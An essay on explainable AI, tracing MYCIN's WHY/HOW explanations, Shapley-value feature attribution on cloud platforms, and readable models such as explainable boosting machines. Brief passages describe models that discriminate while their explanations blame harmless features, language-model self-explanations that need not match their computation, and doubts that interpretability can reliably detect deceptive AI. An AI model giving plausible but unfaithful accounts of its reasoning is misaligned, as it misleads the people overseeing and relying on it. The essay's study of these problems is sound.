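# Whether AI systems will explain themselves, and what built-in explanation would require of machine learning platforms

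## What it would mean for an AI system to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people the reasons for an AI system's outputs, such as why it refused a loan, flagged a scan or preferred one answer to another. This is difficult because engineers train most current AI systems on data instead of writing them by hand, so they cannot find the reasons by reading the program. Researchers have worked on explanation since the 1970s, and around 2020 some software market analysts expected it to become an ordinary product feature.

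Miller (2019), who worked at G2, a company that publishes reviews of business software, named "explainable answers" as the next big thing in AI and analytics in *The Data Toolbox*, and expected buyers to begin insisting on explanation rather than treating it as nice to have. Futurum Group's *Artificial Intelligence Predictions for 2020* predicted that by the end of that year, the chief legal officers of most enterprises would require a plain-language explanation for each model. In *How to Make Algorithms Which Explain Themselves*, Miller (2021) repeated the 2019 forecast and reported that machine learning platforms had begun to "bake explainability features into their products". A machine learning platform is the software on which a company builds, trains, deploys and monitors its models; Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell one as a cloud service. Miller conceded that the explanation tools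 IBM, Amazon and Google sold at the time handled only some kinds of algorithm.

"Explain themselves" can mean at least three things here. It can mean that the platform attaches an explanation to every output by default, so no specialist has to add one later (integrated explainability). It can mean that the model gives its own account in words (self-explanation). Or it can mean that the account matches the computation that produced the output. A platform can provide integrated explainability with a chart drawn by a separate program, and a chatbot provides a self-explanation whenever someone types "why?" and gets an answer. In both cases, the explanation may not match the computation. Most of what Miller described in 2021 concerns integrated explainability, although the article's title suggests self-explanation.

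### Why a trained model does not come with reasons

A trained model is a long piece of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it. To train one that predicts whether a borrower will repay, engineers feed in the records of past borrowers, and a training program compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After many rounds the numbers stay fixed, and each new application goes through the same arithmetic. If there are five numbers, one for each fact about the applicant, a person can read from them how much income counts in favour and how much missed payments count against. A neural network, though, combines the inputs into intermediate numbers and combines those into further ones through many layers, and it may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

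None of these carries a label. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody decided that a certain number should stand for missed payments, and it probably does not stand for any one thing. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic looked at single neurons, the units that each compute one intermediate number. A few matched a recognisable word or concept, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones, writes Dario Amodei, the company's head, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers have since learned to pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, and have found more than 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

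A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms the lists layer by layer, and converts the result into a guess at the next word. Repeating this many times produces an essay or an answer. The lists in the middle are the model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as hard to decode. The network's adjustable numbers stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations change with every input, so an explanation of a particular answer has to be true of the activations the model computed while producing it.

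### Convincing explanations and true ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard vocabulary. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

An invented loan shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose a lender's model has picked up from old records that people who apply after midnight default more often, and gives the hour so much weight that it settles most cases. A woman with heavy card debts applies at one in the morning, and the lender turns her down. The letter blames the card debts. She believes it, and so would most loan officers, since card debt is the sort of thing that sinks applications. But if she paid off the cards and applied again at the same hour, the model would refuse her again. The letter was plausible and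 unfaithful. A letter that blamed the hour would have been faithful, and she might well have taken it for a misprint. (Paying off the cards to see what happens is a counterfactual test: change an input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.)

Miller's 2021 article also discusses a loan. Merry Marwig, a colleague at G2, says in it that poor credit or an earlier bankruptcy would be a straightforward reason for a refusal, but that the trouble starts when the reason lies in a mass of data and computation that nobody can easily explain. The midnight case is worse because a straightforward reason is available, but it is the wrong one.

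*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that researchers can measure plausibility by asking users. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this does not work for faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve users' decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system worked. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads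 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and somebody will always find an input on which it misleads. Measuring the degree of faithfulness remains hard. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating them is still an open problem.

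### MYCIN, a program that did explain itself

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. The group wrote down what specialists knew as several hundred if-then rules, instead of training the program. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty, that it is *Neisseria*.

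MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude an identity and tried to establish their conditions, each of which might become a goal with rules of its own. Where it had no rule for a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer. It kept a record, the history tree, of every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why.

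*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which a program asks a doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three findings it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to complete: given those findings, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that uses the category to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down, to the way the program established a finding. When the doctor types HOW for the finding about oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

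These commands grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version would be useful to doctors as well. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Randall Davis then turned it into WHY and added HOW. The translation was easy to build because all the rules drew on the same 60 building blocks, so the group needed a template for each block rather than a text for each rule. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they wanted good explanations more than anything else in a program of this kind. Clancey (2019) recalled that the group also used the explanations every day to refine its medical models.

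MYCIN's explanations of its rules were faithful by construction, because the rule it displayed was the rule it was running. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this approach with canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Someone can later change the code without updating the canned text, which makes the explanation false. Text generated directly from the code changes with it. But MYCIN could not translate its interpreter, the part that decided which rule to try and when, so its builders wrote any explanation of those decisions into the explanation routines by hand.

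### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, discovered how little they contained when he tried to teach medical students with them. One of the examples that Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule. It could not add that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put that in. (Physicians, Clancey noticed, very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct either.)

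MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids, and a student would naturally look for a medical reason, but the program simply tried rules in numerical order and the alcoholism rule had the lower number. In other places the order did reflect a doctor's strategy, as when the program considered meningitis before it considered whether the infection was bacterial, but whoever wrote the rule had not stated that strategy in the program.

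Swartout found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's blood calcium was high, but not what calcium does to a heart on digitalis. The programmer had needed that fact to write the program, but the program could run without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, in which a second program wrote the dosing program from medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so. A doctor could get a justification from that record.

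Even MYCIN could explain only which rules had led to its advice, not why those rules were good ones. Its account of the rules was true, but Wallis and Shortliffe write in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that it accurately described only a portion of the program's reasoning.

Learned models lose both. Swartout noted that explanations made from code are understandable only if the names in the code stand for things the user knows about. MYCIN met that condition because people had written every rule in doctors' terms. With a neural network, an engineer could log every multiplication on the way to an output, and the log would be as faithful as anything MYCIN printed, but it would explain nothing because no number in it has a name. The gap behind the rules also gets wider. Somebody knew about tetracycline and bones, but there is nobody to ask about the weight that the imaginary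 lender's model gives to the hour, which comes only from a pattern in old records.

Developers have often turned to post hoc explanation instead, in which a separate procedure explains a model that wasn't designed to be explained. Feature attribution, for example, scores each input by how much it affected the output. Others build models to be readable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg would want these models checked too, because calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified.

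Users can ask a language model for its reasons, as they could with MYCIN's WHY command, and get them in fluent English. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. MYCIN replied by printing a record, whereas a language model generates its reply word by word, like all its other text, and the reply need not match the computation behind the earlier answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of self-explanations likewise focus on plausibility.

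Amodei's 2025 essay set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei compares it to an MRI scanner, a diagnostic tool for developers, and Anthropic could meet the goal without any borrower ever receiving a reason. A reply, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, supports the research but doubts that it will ever be highly reliable, because the tools miss things and finding no sign of deception in a model does not prove that there is none.

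## Feature scores attached to a credit model on a cloud platform

Feature attribution is the main form of explanation that the big cloud platforms built. Amazon added it to SageMaker, its machine learning platform, in December 2020 as part of a service called Clarify. Amazon's Clarify tutorial uses a credit model, so readers can follow one bad rating from the loan records to the list of reasons.

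The Amazon Web Services (AWS) tutorial *Credit risk prediction and explainability with Amazon SageMaker* starts from German loan records. Each record lists 20 facts about a borrower, such as savings, age and the purpose of the loan, and whether the borrower turned out to be a good risk. The code trains a model with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees and adds up their results. The model gives each new applicant a probability of being a good risk, and Clarify then produces a table with a row for each applicant and a score for each feature. For the applicant with the lowest probability, the three features that lowered the rating most were having no current account, a loan purpose recorded as "others", and a category that combines single men with women who are not single.

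An applicant who received that list would learn little from the last item, which leaves open whether sex or marital status made the difference. Swartout's condition for explaining a program from its code was that the names in the code stand for things the user knows about, and the same condition applies to the columns of a spreadsheet. The score may be exact and still refer to a category that nobody outside the lender would use.

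### How the Shapley value divides up a prediction

Clarify's scores are estimates of Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* explains that Clarify treats the prediction as the game and the features as the players. The Shapley value is calculated by adding each feature to every possible combination of the others and averaging the changes in the prediction. This avoids a problem with the simpler method of dropping one feature and measuring how far the prediction moves. When two features carry nearly the same information, dropping either one may change almost nothing, so both would look unimportant.

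In an invented example, a lender's model has two inputs, income and debt, and an applicant has a low income and heavy debts. With neither fact known, her predicted risk of default is 0.30, the average for all the lender's applicants. It is 0.40 with only her income known, 0.50 with only her debt known, and 0.70 with both. If her income is considered first, it raises the risk by 0.10 and her debt then raises it by 0.30. If her debt is considered first, each raises it by 0.20. Averaging over the two orders gives income a score of 0.15 and debt a score of 0.25. The scores add up to 0.40, the difference between the average risk of 0.30 and her predicted risk of 0.70.

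For any number of features M, Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, give the score of feature i as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

where S runs over all subsets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the subset, and f(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

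*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) combines this idea with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. It proves that only one way of writing a prediction as a sum of feature scores has all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input scores zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall (consistency).

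One of the methods compared with SHAP was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many variations of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. Its designers set those weights by rule of thumb, so its scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weighting and the Shapley weighting divide the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

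The proof assumes that f(S) is already defined. But a trained credit model needs all 20 inputs to calculate anything, so somebody has to decide what f(S) should be when S contains only the applicant's income.

### From a million subsets to 2,000

Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number, so 50 features have more than a thousand trillion. Hardt and colleagues therefore built Clarify on Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, which uses only a small sample of the subsets.

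The program first draws a subset, say income, age and savings. It then makes up a synthetic applicant who has the real applicant's income, age and savings and takes the other 17 values from the baseline, a comparison applicant. It runs the model on this made-up person and records the prediction. The tutorial asks for 2,000 such samples, about 0.2% of all the subsets. Finally, the program fits a linear formula to the recorded predictions, consisting of a starting value plus one score for each feature that came from the real applicant. It picks the scores that make the squared errors as small as possible, and it weights each subset by

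$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With 20 features, a subset of one feature gets a weight of 0.05, which is 48,620 times the weight of a subset of ten. The largest weights go to the subsets that show what a feature does alone or when added to nearly all the others. For the empty and full subsets, the weight formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the program makes the linear formula match the predictions for those two subsets exactly, so the scores always add up.

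For the two-feature loan, the fit gives the same answer as the averaging. The starting value has to be 0.30 and the scores have to total 0.40, so if income scores a, debt scores 0.40 − a. For income alone, the formula gives 0.30 + a, where the model gave 0.40. For debt alone, it gives 0.70 − a, where the model gave 0.50. The errors are therefore a − 0.10 and 0.20 − a. Both subsets have the same weight, so the sum of the squared errors is smallest when a is 0.15.

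Lundberg and Lee proved that this holds for any number of features, as long as the program uses every subset. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives the result in a different way and stresses the same condition. A sample of subsets gives only an estimate, although Lundberg and Lee's simulations came close to the exact values with far fewer subsets. Later work has improved the estimates. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats the Shapley value as the solution of a weighted least squares problem. By the time of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers had worked out the bias and variance of the sampled scores and devised an unbiased estimator.

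The shortcut still takes time because each explanation requires running the model thousands of times. In tests by Hardt and colleagues on enlarged copies of the German credit data, computing feature scores for 1,000 applicants on one machine took 16 minutes and cost 13 cents. For 100,000 applicants, it took more than 13 hours and cost $6.43. Using two machines, and all the processor cores in each, cut the larger job to three hours and 17 minutes. The lender Zopa, one of Clarify's early customers, used it on a fraud model and ran millions of predictions on synthetic cases. Its data scientists gave underwriters the highest-scoring features behind each fraud warning. They worked on a separate system that customers never saw, so delays did no harm. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022) announced feature scores for live predictions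 as well.

### Compared with whom?

In the invented loan example, the comparison group was everyone who applies to the lender. Suppose the lender instead compares the same woman with people who already have heavy debts, whose average predicted risk is 0.50.

| Comparison group (invented figures) | Neither known | Income only | Debt only | Both | Income's score | Debt's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
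| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| People with heavy debts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The model, the applicant and the prediction are the same as before, but the main reason has switched from debt to income. Both rankings are correct, because her debts distinguish her from the average applicant but barely from other people in debt.

AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* tells customers to expect this and calls the choice of baseline crucial. The credit tutorial deliberately uses the most common value of each feature, then checks that the model rates the resulting imaginary person as a good risk, since the aim is to explain bad ratings. If a customer doesn't choose a baseline, Clarify computes one by grouping similar records in the data, which is convenient but means that nobody has decided what the scores compare the applicant with.

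AWS also suggests that the baseline use the applicant's own values for demographic attributes and other features that nobody can act on. Those features are then the same in every synthetic applicant, so they score exactly zero, however heavily the model uses them. There is a decent reason for this, since people want to hear about things they can change, but it can hide a fault in the model. The imaginary lender's model refuses people for applying after midnight. The hour gets the largest score against a baseline of daytime applicants, and the lender finds the fault. If the baseline uses the applicant's own hour instead, the hour scores zero and the card debts probably get the largest score. The misleading letter about card debts would then be based on correct Shapley values.

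Filling in the missing features also causes a problem. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average prediction over cases that share the known values, so if the applicant is known to be 19, the missing features should come from other 19-year-olds. Because this is hard to compute, they approximate it by treating the features as independent of one another. Clarify inserts the baseline's values. Either way, the program can test a 19-year-old who has spent more than seven years in the same job. The training data contains nobody like that, so the prediction may be close to arbitrary, but it still affects the scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on how the missing features are filled in, and better sampling cannot fix this problem.

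### What researchers found when they tested the scores

Much of the early evidence for these methods concerned how plausible their explanations seemed. Lundberg and Lee reported user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than its rivals did. Hardt and colleagues describe how the German football league applied Clarify to a model that predicts whether a shot will go in. Over all shots, the angle and the distance to the goal mattered most. For one goal by Jadon Sancho, the top scores went instead to the pressure from defenders, the distance to the goal and the number of players. Hardt and colleagues find this convincing because Sancho had run clear of the defence before scoring. The example shows that the explanation fits the match, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation fits the model.

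In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a more direct test on methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. If a highlighted picture reflects what the network has learned, scrambling the weights should ruin the picture. Some methods passed, but the pictures from two others, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed even with the upper layers scrambled. The result is old and concerns images, so it is not evidence against Shapley scores for loans. It matters to platform customers, though, because Microsoft still listed both methods among its explanation tools for image models in March 2026.

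In a 2022 study of disagreement between explanation methods, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers found the same in their own measurements, some of which used German credit data. Many practitioners settled such conflicts by choosing the method they liked best. LIME and SHAP weight the evidence differently and so measure different things, which means that disagreement between them does not prove either one wrong. But someone who has seen only one chart won't know that another method would have ranked the reasons differently.

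Two years before that, Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown that a model could discriminate by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations attributed its decisions to harmless features. A regulator therefore cannot clear a model based on its feature scores if its owner has a motive to hide something. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* also acknowledges that adversarial attacks can affect feature attributions much as they can affect predictions.

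The most general objection is a mathematical proof published in 2024 by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the prediction and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. For flexible models such as neural networks, using these scores to infer how the output changes when an input changes can be no better than random guessing. The researchers recommend running the model on changed inputs to answer such questions.

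In the invented loan example, reducing the applicant's debts to the comparison group's level while keeping her income the same would lower her predicted risk from 0.70 to 0.40. Subtracting her debt score of 0.25, measured against the average applicant, gives 0.45 instead. If the lender approves anyone below 0.42, the change would get her the loan, but the estimate based on the score would wrongly suggest another refusal. The two results differ because the score is an average over two orders, and only one of them matches the change she proposes. To tell an applicant what would get her the loan, the lender has to run a counterfactual test.

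There was also no agreed way to decide which method was better. *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (2021), by Verma, Dickerson and others, made this complaint from experience in industry and added that the explanations gave neither developers nor customers anything to act on. One co-author was Su-In Lee, who had created SHAP with Lundberg. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) used one possible measure, how well the highest-scoring features recover the model's prediction. By this measure, a variant that weights the subsets differently had significantly smaller errors than the ordinary Shapley value, even when the model was linear. The three properties that single out the Shapley value therefore do not guarantee that it is best at finding the features that recover a prediction.

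Defenders can reply that the scores correctly answer a narrower question. According to Google Cloud, attributions express only how much a feature affected the prediction relative to the baseline, and customers should choose a baseline that suits their question. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* adds that the scores cannot show whether a model is fair or sound, only whether it uses a feature. AWS's *Model Explainability* appeals to research in philosophy and cognitive science, which has found that people mostly want to know why one thing happened instead of another. On that view, two baselines produce different scores because each corresponds to a different question.

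This seems right, and it answers the complaint that the scores are arbitrary. It also weakens much of the objection based on Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because a method can hardly fail at a task it was never meant to do. It does not help with sampling error, synthetic applicants who could not exist, or owners who want to hide something. It also works only if the reader knows the baseline used for comparison. Without it, someone reading a list such as "debt, income" cannot tell what the narrower question was, so the list does not answer that question either.

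### What the platforms still offer in late 2026

None of the three big platforms attaches scores to every prediction unless the customer sets this up. On Amazon's, customers start a Clarify job themselves. For live predictions, they have to add an explainer to the settings of the endpoint, the address to which applications send their data (AWS, *Configure and create an endpoint*). After that, explanations are on by default (AWS, *ClarifyExplainerConfig*).

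Autopilot, Amazon's tool for building models automatically, comes closer to integrated explainability. It uses Clarify's scores to show how its models make predictions, according to AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot*. Amazon connected the two in March 2021, and Hardt and colleagues report in their paper that year that Autopilot already accounted for 54% of Clarify's explanation jobs. They had also found that customers kept getting the settings wrong, and that automatic configuration, along with other improvements, cut failures by 75%. So much of the demand came from a tool that chose the settings for its users. However, the 54% is a share of jobs run, and many of those explanations may have gone unread.

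Google's customers have to configure a model for attribution when they upload it, then request an explanation instead of a plain prediction. For some automatically built models, they can tick a box during training. Google offers a sampled version of the Shapley value that uses orderings of all the features instead of subsets. Customers can sample from 1 to 50 orderings, out of about 2.4 quintillion for a model with 20 features. For neural networks, Google recommends integrated gradients, which moves in steps from the baseline to the real input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. A third method, XRAI, applies the same idea to regions of an image.

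Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard instead trains a second model, made of decision trees, to imitate the customer's model, and then computes SHAP scores for the imitation. The scores are much faster to calculate for trees, but they reflect the customer's model only as accurately as the imitation does. An imitation of the midnight model might reproduce most of its refusals using other features that late applicants share, and the dashboard would then report those features. Customers have to build the dashboard with a separate job. According to Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python*, it supports only models in the format of scikit-learn, a popular free library, and by default no more than 5,000 rows of test data.

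Amazon and Google are now winding down their explanation services. In 2021, Miller reported that platforms were beginning to build explanation in. Lakshmanan (2021), writing for Google in *Why you need to explain machine learning models*, said that explainable AI "should not be an afterthought" and belonged in every step from data collection to live use. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will switch it off a year later. Google suggests that customers consider the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries.

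Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon will not add new features, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Amazon has also closed Model Monitor, which monitors live models for changes, to new customers (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*).

Microsoft has kept its dashboard but dropped other ways to get an explanation. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked on a Microsoft forum where the charts for automatically built models had gone. A moderator replied that the company had retired them on 15 March and pointed to the dashboard. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* describes an older toolkit that let customers deploy an explainer alongside a live model. Microsoft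 ended support for that generation of the toolkit on 30 June 2026, the software company Board told its customers in *Azure ML*.

Neither Amazon nor Google has given much of a reason. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports that Google has been folding its Vertex AI services into a platform for AI agents, which suggests that its attention has moved to language models. Amazon also directs customers with language models to a newer evaluation service, but it says this service does not replace explanation for ordinary predictive models such as credit-scoring models.

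Amazon tells customers that the free SHAP library is the same engine that Clarify ran on, and it supplies a sample notebook and monitoring code, so the withdrawals are not a judgment on SHAP itself. A lender new to Amazon's platform can still get the same kind of scores, but its own staff have to install the library, choose the baseline and connect the results to the rest of the system. In 2021, Hardt and colleagues gave these tasks as the reason for building Clarify, saying that developers found it tedious to leave their normal work and "write custom code to piece together open source packages".

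## A readable model as the default: explainable boosting machines

A lender does not need a service like Clarify if it trains a glass-box model, one whose whole calculation a person can read. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a glass-box model for data in tables. The best-known argument for using it comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another program, which looked for if-then rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer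 of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that was saving them.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but not what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got prompt treatment and so looked safe. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that gives each feature a single weight. Its weight for asthma was also wrong, but they could see it and change it.

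Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients using the algorithm behind the EBM. It produced a graph for each of the 46 features, where points above zero raised the predicted risk and points below zero lowered it. The graph for asthma had two positions, no and yes, and "yes" was below zero, so any doctor looking at it would know that something was wrong.

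The error is also easy to fix. Someone can delete the graph or redraw it with "yes" above zero. Deleting it stops asthma from affecting the prediction, even though asthmatics who stay at home are in much greater danger than other patients. If the graph is redrawn, a doctor has to judge how far above zero "yes" should be, because so few asthmatics went without intensive treatment that the right figure can't be worked out from the records.

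In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients got care sooner. A conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had also learned such patterns. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-finding program had no rules about them.

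Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who can take as given the care that patients actually receive. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Readability lets someone who knows how hospitals work notice the problem, but it does not settle which of these uses is safe.

### How boosting draws the curves

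Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft researchers, give the form of the model as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a starting value, f_j is the curve for feature j, and f_ij is a grid of values for a selected pair of features. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the predicted probability of "yes", and g turns it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Log odds can take any value, so adding the terms can't push the probability below 0 or above 1.

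All the curves start flat. The program takes one feature, say age, and builds a small decision tree that can split patients only by age. The tree estimates how far off the current predictions are in each age range. The program adds a small fraction of that correction to the age curve, then moves on to the next feature and works on the errors that remain. It may go through the features thousands of times. Since each tree uses only one feature, the corrections for age add up to a single curve, which the program stores as a table. XGBoost, the method in Amazon's credit tutorial, also adds up small trees, but each tree can mix several features, so the total does not separate into one curve per feature.

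The small steps help when two features carry similar information, because with large steps the model could attribute most of their shared effect to whichever came first. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes the program as taking features strictly in turn, but the developers changed the default in February 2024. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the newer procedure can improve accuracy but may also change the curves.

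After fitting the single curves, the program searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter in combination and keeps the most useful pairs. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model includes ten of 1,035 possible pairs. One is age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

### One prediction, term by term

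Suppose the imaginary lender has trained an EBM on its old records. The woman with heavy card debts applies at one in the morning, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 30%.

| Term (invented figures) | Her value | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −2.2 |
| Hour of application | 1 a.m. | +1.9 |
| Card debt | heavy | +0.6 |
| Income | fairly low | +0.3 |
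| Time in current job | six years | −0.2 |
| Card debt and income together | heavy, fairly low | +0.1 |
| Total | | +0.5 |

A total of 0.5 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, so the lender refuses her. The computer reached that total by looking up five numbers and adding them to the starting value. Those numbers are also the explanation, so it needs no sampling or second model. The hour contributed by far the most, and the lender would probably have noticed its curve before using the model.

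She can also work out what would have changed the decision. Paying off the cards might move the debt term to −0.3 and the pair term to zero. The total would then be −0.5 and the risk 38%, which is still too high for approval. Applying at noon with her debts unchanged might move the hour term to −0.1, which would bring the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. Subtracting a SHAP score from a prediction is not guaranteed to give the model's prediction for the changed application.

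The contributions still involve a comparison, because the program shifts each curve to average zero over the training data. But shifting a curve does not change the vertical distance between two points on it, so the difference between 1 a.m. and noon is 2.0 whatever the comparison group.

### Rudin's argument against black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models from the start. A black box here is a model too complicated for anyone to follow, or one its owner keeps secret.

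Rudin first argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong. Like the imitation behind Microsoft's dashboard, a simple model can also match the outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict reoffending. Race mattered in the formula, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race may have mattered in the formula because it is correlated with age and criminal history.

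This objection is strong against second models that stand in for the first. It is weaker against the result of a counterfactual test, such as "You would have got the loan at noon", because that result can be exactly true of a black box.

Rudin replies that people who make serious decisions need to combine the model with what they know themselves. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see the calculation cannot tell how much to add to the score for it. Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

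Few hospitals or lenders would accept a readable model that was much less accurate than a black box. Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and explain it, and readable models were just as accurate as the black boxes.

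Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. Limited data rarely singles out one best model, and many different models may come close to the best accuracy. Rudin argues that if this collection of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. Very different methods often score about the same, which is evidence that these sets are large. But a large set could consist entirely of complicated models, and Rudin concedes that finding the readable ones can be computationally hard.

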